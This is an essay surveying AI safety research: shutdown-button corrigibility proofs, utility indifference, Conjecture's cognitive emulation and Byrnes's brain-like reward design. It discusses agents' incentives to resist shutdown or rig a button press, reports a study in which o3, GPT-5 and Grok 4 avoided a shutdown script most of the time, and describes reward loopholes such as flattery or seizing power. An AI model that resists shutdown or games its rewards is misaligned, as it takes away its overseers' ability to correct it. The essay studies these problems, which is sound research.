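The research on deference to correction gets closer to an actual design. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. An agent that maximises expected utility has a reason to resist, since it can usually achieve more of its present goal if it keeps running and keeps that goal. They study a simple case with a shutdown button, and look for a utility function under which the agent:

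1. shuts down when someone presses the button;
2. has no incentive to prevent this;
3. has no incentive to press the button itself or cause someone else to;
4. builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too;
5. otherwise pursues its normal task.

"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) argues that penalties for deception or for blocking the shutdown button would probably not work, because an agent that still wanted to resist would look for a method the penalties didn't cover. The paper compares adding such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread.

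If an agent expects 10 points from its task and gets 2 for shutting down when someone presses a button, it would give up some points to keep people away from the button. If it gets 20 points for shutting down, it would rather have someone press the button, and might behave alarmingly to make that happen. Making the two rewards equal removes both incentives, but they won't stay equal as the number of points the agent expects from its task changes.

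Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed a way around this. He imagined a guard who could blow up an AI at the first sign of betrayal. The AI would normally try to take control of the explosives, so he looked for a way to make it indifferent to them. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, *U*_N scores the normal task, *U*_S scores shutting down, and the agent's utility is:

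- *U*_N if nobody presses the button;
- *U*_S + E[*U*_N | not pressed] − E[*U*_S | pressed] if someone does.

E is the expected value given the agent's first action. The extra terms add the utility the agent would have expected without the interruption and subtract the utility it expects from shutting down. Its expected total is the same whether or not someone presses the button, so it won't give up any utility to change the chance of a press. It also shuts down when told to, because by then nothing it does can change the extra terms.

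But the agent now plans as if nobody will ever press the button. If it writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site, it won't accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery obey a shutdown command. This violates the fourth requirement.

The agent can also raise its expected score by arranging for the button to be pressed when it has bad luck. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5 points. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so E[*U*_N | not pressed] is 10, and the agent prefers to build the arm. A more powerful agent might take wild gambles and arrange for its own shutdown whenever they failed.

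Soares and colleagues think a different way of handling "what if" questions might fix the coin problem, but they consider the problem with successors harder. They also note that "shut down" is hard to define for a machine halfway through constructing a building. Holtman later proved in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) that a safety layer could make arbitrarily advanced utility maximisers corrigible in a large class of "non-hostile universes". In a hostile universe, something might be strong enough to break the layer.

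### Ranking safety above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, doesn't try to balance the task against shutdown. He gives the agent five separate utilities, in order of priority:

1. Deference: wait for human approval before acting.
2. Switch access: leave the off switch as likely to work as it would have been.
3. Truthfulness: make only true statements.
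4. Low impact: avoid changing how achievable a range of other aims would be.
5. Usefulness: do the task.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of these, with the weights far enough apart that success at the task can never compensate for a safety violation. Suppose the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the task scores between −1 and 1. Deference scores +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval, so acting without approval loses 14 points relative to waiting. The agent could gain at most 8 + 3 + 2 = 13 points on truthfulness, impact and the task by acting, so it waits.

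For a game with a single round, Nayebi proves that the best policy meets every requirement in the 2015 list except the one about successors, which doesn't apply there. The first utility directly rewards waiting, which makes the result less surprising, and the proof shows that the other incentives can't override that reward. It doesn't show that the agent will do good, and Nayebi also proves that a corrigible agent can be harmful and that a helpful agent can be incorrigible. His guarantee of benefit requires an overseer to stop the agent whenever its action would be worse than shutting down. That could be very hard if the agent's plans are too complicated for the overseer to judge.

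The utilities don't have to be perfect. If the learned total is off by at most ε_model, and the agent's plans fall short of the best possible by at most ε_ctrl, the chance of a violation in one round is at most *C*(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model), where *C* depends on the gaps between the weights. But the limit on ε_model has to hold for every possible history, including ones unlike anything in training. Developers can measure the error only on samples, so a distribution shift could break this assumption undetected.

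The theorem for many rounds also covers successors, because any agent that the first one creates inherits its utilities. But it requires a demanding condition. The agent values a reward one round away γ times as much as one now, and each of three safety margins must exceed 2*B*γ/(1 − γ), where *B* is the largest total that the five utilities can reach in one round. One margin is never larger than the fourth weight, while *B* is always more than four times that weight. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, so the agent must care very little about anything beyond its next move. The factor that multiplies the errors also grows more than ninefold with each round, and passes 400 million by the tenth. The theorem therefore hardly applies to agents that plan over months, which are the kind people most need to be able to shut down.

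Nayebi also considers what anyone could verify if an attacker altered the agent, and proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. For any computer program, one can build an agent that misbehaves if and only if that program eventually stops. An algorithm that could always predict the misbehaviour could also tell whether any program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible. Checking a limited number of steps is still feasible, and the result doesn't prevent engineers from proving things about a particular agent that they built to be easy to verify. It is therefore a reason to design agents for verification instead of hoping to inspect arbitrary ones later.

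In the 2025 paper, Nayebi called the scheme "implementable" and described the remaining work as ordinary machine learning, such as scoring truthfulness by checking claims against retrieved documents. In the version published in February 2026, Nayebi instead calls the scheme a complete formal solution and says the results "do not constitute a turn-key solution for current LLMs" (large language models).

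### Other routes to shutdown

Some researchers propose making the agent unsure of its goal. If it treats a person's wish to stop it as evidence that it is doing something wrong, it has a reason to comply. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that this reason weakens if the person is irrational or the agent is overconfident. It also notes that an agent that considers its goal settled sees human intervention only as interference.

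*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task. Utilities are non-Archimedean when no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another. Nayebi's weights approximate such utilities.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes removing the preference that causes the problem. His agent has preferences between lives of the same length, but none between a shorter life and a longer one, so it has no reason to give anything up for more time. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained small agents to behave this way. The agents collected coins on a grid and could press a button to extend the game. They learned to choose short and long games almost equally often, and to collect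 nearly as many coins as possible in whichever they chose.

Thorstad objects that such an agent gives up coins it could have had by extending the game, and that this loss could be arbitrarily large. The objection is strongest for agents that must look after themselves to be useful, such as a robot that needs to recharge. It matters less if people decide how long the agent runs.

Thorstad also doubts that shutdown is as hard to secure as these designs assume. Thornley proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers the outcome of staying on will reliably prevent its own shutdown. Thorstad responds with the example of his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting off the ground but drops it when told to. An agent could prefer to keep working and also prefer to stop when asked. This is a fair criticism of arguments that treat resistance as inevitable, but designers still have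 to make sure that the agent has the preference for stopping when asked and keeps it.

The behaviour of trained models doesn't fully support either side. Thorstad reports a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models solved maths problems and learned partway through that continuing would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A Google DeepMind team later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. A theory of ideal agents explains why a system might resist shutdown, but it doesn't predict that a clearer instruction would make so much difference.

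### Whether there is a precise theory to find

According to *Something like realism about rationality*, on Issa Rice's wiki, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018. He used it for the view that intelligence is more like momentum than evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum in a short equation. Biologists need the concept of fitness, but nobody can write a simple formula for it, because it depends on almost everything about an organism and its surroundings.

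Ngo doubted the realist view because human minds, animal minds and neural networks all look messy. People cope with many situations that evolution never prepared them for, which might suggest a simple underlying principle. Ngo replied that animals can also thrive in new environments without fitness becoming any easier to formalise. He later narrowed the disagreement to how much the limiting case of unlimited intelligence reveals about the AI systems people are worried about.

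One defence compares agent foundations to early astronomy. People who insisted that planets move in perfect circles were wrong, but they were closer to the eventual laws than anyone who thought the motions too complicated for mathematics. Nate Soares of MIRI gave a more recent example from the 1970s, when programmers built expert systems from many improvised rules. They could have concluded that reasoning under uncertainty was too messy for theory. Judea Pearl and others then developed probabilistic graphical models, which replaced many of those rules with a few clear principles.

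A critic answered that these models displaced expert systems in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks eventually displaced expert systems nearly everywhere else. The example supports both sides. Pearl's work shows that a precise theory can exist where people saw only special cases, but engineers later built much more capable systems without such a theory.

Some people who reject realism still value the research because clearer concepts could help developers notice and explain safety problems, even if no exact equations exist. This is a more modest hope than deriving a safe design from a theory. The five-and-ten problem already helps in this way by exposing a mistake that a designer might otherwise make.

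Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, call this research one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety. In 2016, the foundation Open Philanthropy declared strong reservations about MIRI's research. A year later, Daniel Dewey, who led the foundation's technical AI safety work, wrote that he thought the approach was unlikely to apply to the first powerful systems. He saw more promise in training AI to reason by learning from people. He still saw a case for some funding, because few other groups were exploring MIRI's assumptions and the benefit would be large if they proved correct.

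Ngo, once a sceptic, has since come close to the realist view. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he calls the principles of agency "scale-free", meaning that evidence from economics, sociology and politics can inform work on AI, and vice versa. But his change of mind doesn't settle the question, and nobody has yet produced the kind of theory realists expect.

Kosoy's defence relies less on elegance and more on the success of machine learning, which she regards as strong evidence that learning is central to thought. She builds on statistical and computational learning theory, which studies when a learner can find a good model from data. She starts from AIXI and looks for what it lacks. When Petillo asked why she didn't concentrate on the systems companies actually use, she said that mathematicians don't yet understand why deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) works. She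 hopes to incorporate an explanation once someone finds one. She also wants a theory broad enough to include people, because to learn human values, an AI needs an account of what it means for a human to have them.

She thinks this is needed even if AIs learn by imitating people. To defend against dangerous AIs, an AI would have to plan better than any human, in conditions far outside those covered by human-written data, and nobody knows whether its good behaviour would carry over. This is a strong argument that current methods are missing something, but a weaker one for her programme, since other researchers propose to fill the gap by studying deep learning directly.

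### MIRI's change of course

MIRI eventually decided that the theory would not be ready in time. In January 2024 it ranked policy and public communication above research, and said it had grown more pessimistic about technical work succeeding unless policy provided more time. Kosoy told Petillo that she had not followed this shift. At the time, she expected dangerous AI to be several decades away, and she argued that a delay is useful only if someone uses it to develop the theory.

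Her disagreement with MIRI is therefore mostly about time. MIRI has not given up the idea that safety requires a deep understanding of minds, and it now cites the difficulty of the research as a reason for alarm. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* presents the shutdown problem as a main source of MIRI's confidence that aligning AI is hard, under the heading "'Intelligent' (Usually) Implies 'Incorrigible'". The failure of utility indifference shows that an obvious solution doesn't work, but it is much weaker evidence that no solution exists, because few people have worked on the problem and the proposals of 2025 and 2026 avoid some of the original failures.

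## Building AI that reasons the way people do

MIRI had no ideal agents to study, so it had to work from mathematics. Human minds do exist, and people have long experience of what those minds can do and how they fail. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour, who founded the London start-up Conjecture in 2022, hoped to build AI that would succeed and fail in those familiar ways. Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposes programs that would play chess well "for the same reasons humans are good at chess".

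### The proposal and its premises

A cognitive emulation would copy the steps of human thought but not the neurons that carry them out. A step could run on a neural network or on ordinary code, as long as it produced what a human mind would logically produce and no unaccounted-for computation happened in the background. Conjecture calls computation "Magic" when it works but nobody knows why. This includes most of modern machine learning and, Conjecture concedes, a lot of human intuition. Designers would use as little Magic as possible and mark where they use it, much as Rust programmers mark code "unsafe" when the language's usual memory checks don't cover it.

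Conjecture wanted these systems to be bounded, meaning that their makers would know in advance what the systems could not do. It did not expect them to be fully aligned, so people could not rely on them to pursue humanity's interests unsupervised, and a careless or malicious user could still do great harm with them. It planned to use bounded systems to speed up research on the harder problem of aligning AI more capable than people.

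The argument has three premises:

1. People can follow the reasoning of a system that solves problems by human-like steps.
2. People know the limits of human abilities, and their laws and institutions are adapted to those limits.
3. A system that keeps to human-like steps and human limits can't do much that people are unprepared for.

If these claims are true, the makers' confidence would come from how they built the system, which fits the definition of safe by design. Conjecture also suggests a test: any arrangement that includes human workers should keep working in much the same way if emulations replace them.

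Conjecture withheld most technical details because other companies were racing to build powerful AI. Five months later, Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) ruled out ever larger models, autonomous agents, big black boxes and systems trained end to end with gradient descent. Developers would instead keep a person involved and build libraries of "AI macros", small procedures that each do one human-level task. Conjecture promised "guarantees about what the system will do", but whether it can keep that promise depends on how much Magic remains inside the macros.

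### A task done in readable steps

Suppose an insurer gets a letter from a customer whose kitchen has flooded. The policy covers burst pipes but not slow leaks. One large network could read the letter, the policy and the plumber's bill, and answer "Pay £1,300." If the answer is wrong, nobody can point to the mistake. A system of readable steps would:

1. find the date of the flood in the letter;
2. check that the policy was in force on that date;
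3. decide whether the letter describes a burst pipe, a slow leak or neither;
4. if it was a burst pipe, take the plumber's bill of £1,500 and subtract the first £200, which the customer has to pay;
5. pay the rest if it is under £2,000, and otherwise ask a person.

An auditor can check this reasoning step by step. Ordinary code can compare dates, subtract and enforce the payment limit. But customers describe floods in countless ways, so the steps that require judgement, such as finding the date and identifying the cause, still depend on an opaque language model. An odd phrase in the letter may lead the model to mistake a slow leak for a burst pipe, and nobody can list such phrases in advance.

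The steps do limit the damage. Because the model can only name one of three causes, the worst result for any one claim is a wrong refusal or a wrong payment of less than £2,000. This restriction resembles the guards that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend around poorly understood components, and it works whether or not the model thinks like a person. The limit gets weaker as tasks get harder, because nobody can restrict the answer to three options when the step is "propose a strategy for the company".

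Anthropic's *Making agentic workflows trustworthy and verifiable with a custom DSL* (2026) presents a research assistant with a similar structure. One component writes a plan in a restricted programming language, another interprets the plan, and several models carry out the tasks in it. The language is Turing-incomplete, meaning it can't express every possible computation. Such a restriction can let developers check properties of a plan before it runs, even though no algorithm can check those properties for every possible program, as Nayebi's proof illustrates. But checking the plan doesn't show what the models will do inside each task.

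An opaque network can also write the steps. In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, Leahy and Alfour (2024) take inspiration from Voyager, a system in which GPT-4 plays the video game Minecraft by writing short programs called skills. GPT-4 acts in the game only through these skills, and later skills can reuse earlier ones. Some skills, such as "craftChest", are sensible, but Leahy and Alfour consider others, such as "mineFiveCoalOresV2" and "catchFiveFishSafely", badly designed. People can read each program, but they also have to work out what hundreds of them do together. Leahy and Alfour want people to review the code before it runs, monitor it while it runs and study the record afterwards, so safety would depend on inspection as well as design.

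### Cognitive Software

The roadmap treats AI as a problem in software engineering. "Cognitive software" carries out instructions that someone could write on a sheet of paper and expect an intern to follow reasonably well. Leahy and Alfour compare current AI development to work on the Oracle database, whose programmers, according to an anonymous story, run millions of tests after changing a single line because nobody understands all the code. They think AI developers are worse off, because they can't test each part of a network separately.

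Their plan had five phases:

1. Build a platform, tactics.dev, on which people can easily write and run programs that call language models.
2. Develop CTAC, a language halfway between a programming language and the instructions people type to a chatbot.
3. Combine many programs of similar difficulty without losing track of what they do together.
4. Teach a model new knowledge piece by piece, checking what it learns from each piece.
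5. Write programs that emulate human cognition, including the tricks for finding proofs that mathematicians mostly pass on by word of mouth.

The fourth phase would deal with the opaque component. Leahy and Alfour imagine "Empty Language Models" that first learn patterns but no facts. Developers would then add only the facts an application needs and watch how the model generalised from them. This would be one way to build a chatbot that never had the knowledge to help make a weapon. It would only work if a model can learn to use language and reason without picking up many facts, which may be impossible, since models learn both at once from ordinary text. Leahy and Alfour couldn't afford to try it, so they worked on further training for existing models instead.

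When the roadmap appeared, tactics.dev was open to users and CTAC was an early proof of concept. Later that month Conjecture published tutorials on building a text-based game and a copy of the web game Infinite Craft with the platform. Leahy and Alfour wrote that they had already done a fair amount of work on the last two phases, but they put off explaining what human cognition is until "another day". Conjecture's *Tactics* advertised for partners and called the product "the foundation of Cognitive Emulation". In March 2026 Leahy announced that the Conjecture project was ending and that he was joining ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI.

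Conjecture's public products were therefore tools for writing software around language models, not emulations of how people solve hard problems. The company's closure is weak evidence that the idea can't work, since a small company can close for many reasons. But the first premise still hasn't been publicly tested on the kind of task where it is most doubtful.

### How much of human thought people can follow

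Most people can explain how they do long division, but not how they recognise a friend's face. Chess involves both kinds of thinking. One reader of the proposal, an amateur player, remarked that AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, seemed to play much as people do. The reader looked only a few moves ahead and relied mostly on a feel for good positions, which they had gained through practice and could not convey in words. If that is typical, a large part of any program that plays chess well for the same reasons people do will be opaque.

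Roman Leventov, who writes about AI safety, raised a broader objection in reply to Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation*. He argued that people are hard to interpret, hard to persuade and easy to manipulate, and that their ethics are poor. He added that dividing a system into parts doesn't automatically make it transparent, so builders have to show that each design is. He would rather aim for something better than a human mind from the start.

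Another reader, with a background in neuroscience, answered that people are hard to control mainly because nobody has full access to their brains. Someone who could read and edit every connection in a person's brain, restore it to an earlier state and run it through thousands of test situations would have a great deal of control over that person. The makers of an emulation would have this access, but developers already have it for language models and still can't predict much of what those models will do.

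A better answer is that an emulation could copy only the methods people can explain, such as an accountant's checks, and leave out intuition. This defends the first premise but makes the system less useful, because experts seem to need intuition most in original research, which Conjecture wanted its systems to accelerate.

### Whether human-level systems are safe

Conjecture wrote that people have a lot of experience in building safe and beneficial systems at the human level. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, replied that people don't know how to do this. He wrote that they can't seem to design a corporation or an economy whose most powerful leaders behave responsibly, and that even organisations devoted to AI safety have joined the race for more powerful AI. He pointed out that Conjecture was keeping its own methods secret because of that race.

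Another reader replied that people have at least improved, since food and medicine are much safer than they were in Victorian times. Conjecture also says that humans are not "inherently aligned", but it claims that people know under what conditions human thinking works tolerably well, or at least does limited damage. This is a reasonable answer to Dai if the aim is only to avoid irreversible disaster, because societies have survived many crimes and bad governments. But they survived partly because even the worst rulers needed other people's cooperation and eventually died, and an emulation might not have either of those limits.

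Human behaviour also depends on motives. Conjecture wants systems that are as safe as people "for the same reasons", and one reader asked whether building them would require knowing those reasons. Conjecture doesn't explain them. It expects emotions, values and desires to be mostly incidental to human-like thinking, so designers could largely leave them out and get a system that is easy to direct.

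That creates a problem for Conjecture's test. An accountant who is told to falsify the books may refuse out of conscience or fear of prison. An emulation with the accountant's skills but neither of those motives might comply, so replacing the accountant would change how the firm behaves. If people behave decently largely because of their social drives, designers would have to copy those drives too.

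Conjecture could reply that it never meant emulations to act on their own judgement and that it left misuse to be solved by other means. That reply is consistent, but it makes an emulation safe in the way a well-made tool is safe, so experience with trustworthy people is much less relevant as evidence of its safety.

### Fast copies and unknown limits

Anyone who has one emulation can copy it and run the copies faster than a brain. At a thousand times human speed, an emulation would do a year's thinking in less than nine hours. A thousand of these emulations would do a million years' thinking every year. Several readers objected that such a group would not be a human-level system, even if each member were.

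Even one person's limits are less certain than the second premise suggests. People became far better at arithmetic after they adopted numerals in which a digit's position shows its value, though their brains hadn't changed. An emulation might likewise discover methods that take it well beyond what any person has done, even though each step looks human.

The best defence of this approach is that the speed and number of systems are easy to measure, unlike their motives. Builders can cap both, and Conjecture ruled out swarms of autonomous agents. Large numbers are also harmless in some kinds of work. For example, a thousand emulated clerks handling separate insurance claims would not together have the abilities of a genius.

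In original research, however, an emulation that worked alone at human speed would contribute about as much as one more employee, while Conjecture hoped for a vast acceleration. Emulations would have to run faster or be copied to do more, and experience with people doesn't show at what point that becomes dangerous. The caps also depend on whoever runs the system. Conjecture first wrote that its designs would "limit" systems to a safe range, then corrected this in a footnote to "allow the user to limit".

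### Arriving too late

Conjecture accepted that its path to general AI would be slower. It compared the situation to chess, where AlphaZero was simpler and much stronger than Deep Blue, which had required a great deal of specialised human work. This is an example of what the computer scientist Richard Sutton calls the "bitter lesson", that methods that exploit more computing power tend to beat knowledge that people build in by hand.

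In 2023 a reader who liked the approach guessed that Conjecture would need 10 to 15 years to develop it, while ordinary machine learning would become catastrophically dangerous in about five. The reader thought a project with hundreds or thousands of people and up to billions of dollars might take two or three years, but had little confidence in the cost estimate. Another critic argued that some other AI would probably become capable enough to help with alignment research before emulation was ready, in which case emulation would have lost its main purpose.

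When a reader objected that developers often give up legibility to gain capability, Leahy replied that this is a choice, and therefore a matter for governance. Leahy and Alfour assume in their roadmap that humanity will decide not to build superintelligence straight away, as it has held back from other catastrophic technologies. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill in the US Congress to ban developing superintelligence, but other countries would also have to hold back for the assumption to be correct.

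This is a fair reply to the claim that a safe design is worthless if it loses a race. It also changes the purpose of emulation, which would become a proposal for what to build while the ban protects the world from more dangerous systems. Without a ban, the parts of the idea most likely to survive are those developers can add to the strongest existing models, such as readable plans and restricted actions. One reader urged Leahy to concentrate on these additions. Doing so would avoid most of the delay but leave the largest piece of Magic in place.

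### Copying a brain without understanding it

In whole-brain emulation, researchers would scan a particular person's brain in enough detail to record its neurons and their connections, then simulate them on a computer. In principle, they wouldn't need a theory of cognition, just as a person can photocopy a page in a language they can't read.

According to Conjecture, people would trust a cognitive emulation because they could understand it, whereas they would trust a copied brain because they trusted the person and the copying process, even though the copy would be a black box. A faithful copy would keep the person's conscience, which avoids the problem of the compliant accountant. But it would also keep the person's faults, and its owners could run thousands of fast copies of it. Even a well-behaved copy would not be safe by design, because nobody would know which of its features made it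 safe.

Brain emulation is at an early stage. According to *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution*, Alex Wissner-Gross announced that the company Eon Systems had placed an emulation of a fly's brain in a virtual environment and observed several behaviours. A fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a person. Producing several fly-like behaviours is also a much lower standard than reproducing a particular person's judgement and character.

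Byrnes doubts that anyone can copy a human brain without understanding it. Every scan misses some details and every simulation simplifies others. To know which of these details affect how the person thinks, researchers would have to work out what the brain's circuits are computing. Byrnes expects that people who understood this well enough to repair a faulty copy could already use the same principles to build a brain-like AI that was not a copy of anyone.

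## Copying the source of human motives

Byrnes has worked on the safety of brain-like AI since 2019. Conjecture hoped to copy human reasoning and leave out most human emotions, but Byrnes thinks the drives behind those emotions may be the most useful part to copy. He expects someone to reproduce the brain's way of learning sooner or later, and an AI that learns that way will develop motives whether or not its makers have considered which ones.

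His argument has four premises:

1. Human intelligence comes mainly from a general learning algorithm in the brain, which someone will eventually reverse-engineer or reinvent.
2. What such a learner comes to want depends on its reward function and its experience.
3. The human reward function has helped to produce at least a few wise and kind people.
4. Researchers can find out how it does this and adapt it for an AI.

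If they succeeded, the AI would be safe by design, in that people would trust it because they understood the effects of its reward function. Byrnes doesn't claim that anyone can do this yet.

### A brain in two parts

*[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, part of an online series that Byrnes revised in January 2026, divides the brain into the parts that learn from scratch and the parts that don't. The first group, the Learning Subsystem, takes up more than 90% of the human brain and includes the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Like an untrained neural network, this subsystem starts with random settings and does nothing useful until experience adjusts them.

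The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. It contains evolved rules encoded in the genome, which Byrnes compares to the lines of code in tax software that attach a particular form if a company is in Texas. One rule produces goosebumps in the cold. Another responds to undernourishment by causing hunger, lowering fertility and rewarding the cortex for getting food.

Byrnes thinks the cortex runs roughly similar learning algorithms in squirrels and people. In his view, squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to manage their reputations because their Steering Subsystems reward different things. Similarly, the same machine-learning algorithm can master either chess or Go, depending on its rewards.

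The two subsystems can't easily share information. A mouse runs away when a dark shape expands in the upper part of its view, because the shape is often a diving bird. The mouse has to get this right the first time, so the reaction must be innate. But evolution could not attach the reaction to the visual cortex, which learns its patterns from experience, because the genome doesn't determine which neurons there will represent an expanding dark shape. The Steering Subsystem therefore has a simple visual system of its own, the superior colliculus.

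Some innate drives may be necessary for intelligence. Without curiosity and some pull towards people and language, a brain-like AI might spend forever finding patterns in clouds. Compassion and guilt do not seem to be necessary. Byrnes points to high-functioning sociopaths, who understand the world well but seem to lack some of the usual social drives. Programmers could also give an AI drives that no animal has, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance. Byrnes therefore expects brain-like AI to have inhuman motives by default.

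### How rewards turn into wants

Byrnes believes the brain runs a form of model-based reinforcement learning with an actor and a critic, though nobody has yet built the brain's version on a computer. In such an agent, the actor proposes an action, the world model predicts what would follow, and the critic estimates how much reward that would bring. The agent carries out proposals that the critic rates highly, and the reward function then scores the result. Learning changes the actor, the world model and the critic, but not the reward function.

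The critic learns from its mistakes. Suppose the agent moves from situation *s* to situation *s*′ and receives reward *r*. The reward prediction error is

δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

*V*(*s*) is the critic's estimate of the reward still to come from *s*, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The critic raises *V*(*s*) when δ is positive, which means things went better than estimated, and lowers it when δ is negative.

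In this example, a child finds a biscuit tin. Eating a biscuit gives a reward of 10, and nothing else gives any. Both values start at zero, γ is 0.9, and the critic corrects each estimate by half the error.

| Visit to the tin | δ on opening the tin | Value of the closed tin afterwards | δ on eating | Value of a biscuit in the hand afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Second | 4.5 | 2.25 | 5 | 7.5 |
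| Third | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 8.75 |
| After many visits | 0 | 9 | 0 | 10 |

On the second visit, opening the tin produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, although the child hasn't eaten anything yet. The value has begun to spread backwards from the biscuit to the tin. After many visits the child wants the tin almost as much as the biscuit, and an empty tin produces an error of −9. A child with a good world model can also plan to fetch a chair to reach the tin, or to blame a brother for the missing biscuits, even though the reward function contains nothing about tins, chairs or brothers.

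The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone notes in the magazine Asterisk that some of the brain's dopamine neurons respond much as this formula predicts. Byrnes claims that all human desires, including the desire for justice, come directly or indirectly from innate rewards. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), he points out that MuZero, a game-playing program, would act at random forever rather than start fighting for justice if programmers set its reward to zero. He also cites small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting, sociability and aggression.

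The MuZero example shows that a learner of this kind needs some reward, but the reward need not concern other people. An agent with purely selfish rewards might still cooperate as long as it benefited from doing so. The rodent experiments are better evidence for innate social drives, though a mouse caring for its pups is very different from a person campaigning for prison reform.

### Why kindness is hard to reward

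Developers of a brain-like AI would have to write its reward function. Byrnes expects them to start with an obvious one and fix problems as they appear, which works only while the AI is weak enough to switch off.

Rewards have loopholes, as written rules do, and Byrnes sees no principled difference between a clever solution and a clever loophole. An AI that wants people to like its answers today may merely flatter them. If it wants them to be pleased with it in the long run, he expects it to seize power and brainwash them.

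A programmer might prefer to reward the AI whenever it is kind. But the AI's idea of kindness will be somewhere in a world model that it has learned from scratch. Byrnes imagines that such a model contains entries like "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184", with nothing to show the programmer which pattern is kindness.

Evolution had the same difficulty. Marblestone gives the example of making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. His Steering Subsystem makes the shame unpleasant, but it has no concept of a scientist or admiration. Something must connect the innate reaction to those learned ideas. Cognitive scientists call this the symbol grounding problem.

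Byrnes's solution is a large set of circuits that he calls Thought Assessors, perhaps hundreds or thousands of them. Each one learns to predict a particular signal from the Steering Subsystem. Laughter is one of his best-developed examples:

1. Tickling gives a baby mild signs of danger when it is otherwise safe. Innate circuits detect this combination and trigger laughter.
2. A Thought Assessor, which receives input from many neurons in the Learning Subsystem, tries to predict the laughter.
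3. It keeps its connections to neurons that improve the prediction and weakens the others.
4. As the child forms more abstract ideas about threat and safety, the assessor begins to respond to those too. The grown child may laugh at a rude joke from a friend.

The Steering Subsystem doesn't need the concept of a joke because the assessor's prediction reaches it as a signal it can already use.

Unlike evolution, programmers could try to find the AI's internal pattern for happiness or pain and connect the reward to it directly. Byrnes leans towards doing this. But a brain-like AI would keep learning, so the pattern could change after they found it.

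### Compassion, spite and approval

In 2024, Byrnes proposed a circuit that would produce several social motives. Suppose Ana is thinking about Ben. Innate detectors for faces, voices and gaits have already helped her brain treat him as a person. When she thinks about how he feels, she briefly feels a faint version of it, and her Thought Assessors turn that feeling into signals that innate circuits can use. Whether and how those circuits reward her depends on whether she regards Ben as a friend or an enemy and whether his feelings are about her.

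| | How the other person feels | How the other person feels about Ana |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | *Sympathy Reward*: Ana enjoys a friend's happiness | *Approval Reward*: Ana enjoys a friend's good opinion of her |
| **Enemy** | *Schadenfreude Reward*: Ana enjoys an enemy's suffering | *Provocation Reward*: Ana enjoys annoying an enemy |

Byrnes thinks sympathy and approval come from the same circuit in different situations. He suspects that separate groups of cells produce the hostile versions in a similar way.

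This theory uses Approval Reward to explain much of human behavior, including why people follow norms, seek credit and avoid blame. They do these things because they like others to think well of them. They also imagine the reactions of people who aren't there, and Byrnes believes this develops into pride and conscience. Some people care how Jesus would judge them, or how a cartoon character would, even though the character can't reward them.

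He would not copy all of this into an AI. The simplest way to remove spite would be to make the AI treat everyone as a friend. It could still oppose bullies out of concern for their victims. However, Ana understands Ben's feelings partly by briefly having them herself, so an AI that could never feel spite might misread people who do.

Unrestrained sympathy would be dangerous. An AI that wanted only to make people feel good might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. Byrnes hopes that Approval Reward would counteract this by making the AI proud of respecting people's wishes. He argues that there must be some level of sympathy that is strong enough to matter without overwhelming everything else, but he doesn't know what that level is. The AI would also have to direct its sympathy at the right things. It might care as little about people as most people care about bacteria if the detectors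 that trigger its sympathy were too narrow, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears if they were too broad.

### Two plans and what could go wrong with them

Since at least 2022, Byrnes has considered two general ways to give a brain-like AI good motives. He now regards them as points on a spectrum, and he isn't happy with any part of it.

In one plan, developers instil desires in the trained agent. They use labelled examples to teach it concepts such as honesty and helpfulness, then reward it while those concepts are active. The AI's critic would learn to assign value to honesty, just as the child's critic did to the tin.

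Byrnes worries about what happens as the AI learns more, because a concept may not give a clear answer in unfamiliar cases. For example, the ordinary meaning of "helpful" doesn't settle whether it is helpful to talk someone out of believing in a false god. An AI that invents new technologies will face much stranger questions. Developers could fix its values in advance, but that would prevent moral growth and may leave it with values that make no sense in new conditions. If they let its values change, they can't predict what values it will end up with. Its motivation system is also unlike that of any agent that has ever existed, so experience with people provides little guidance.

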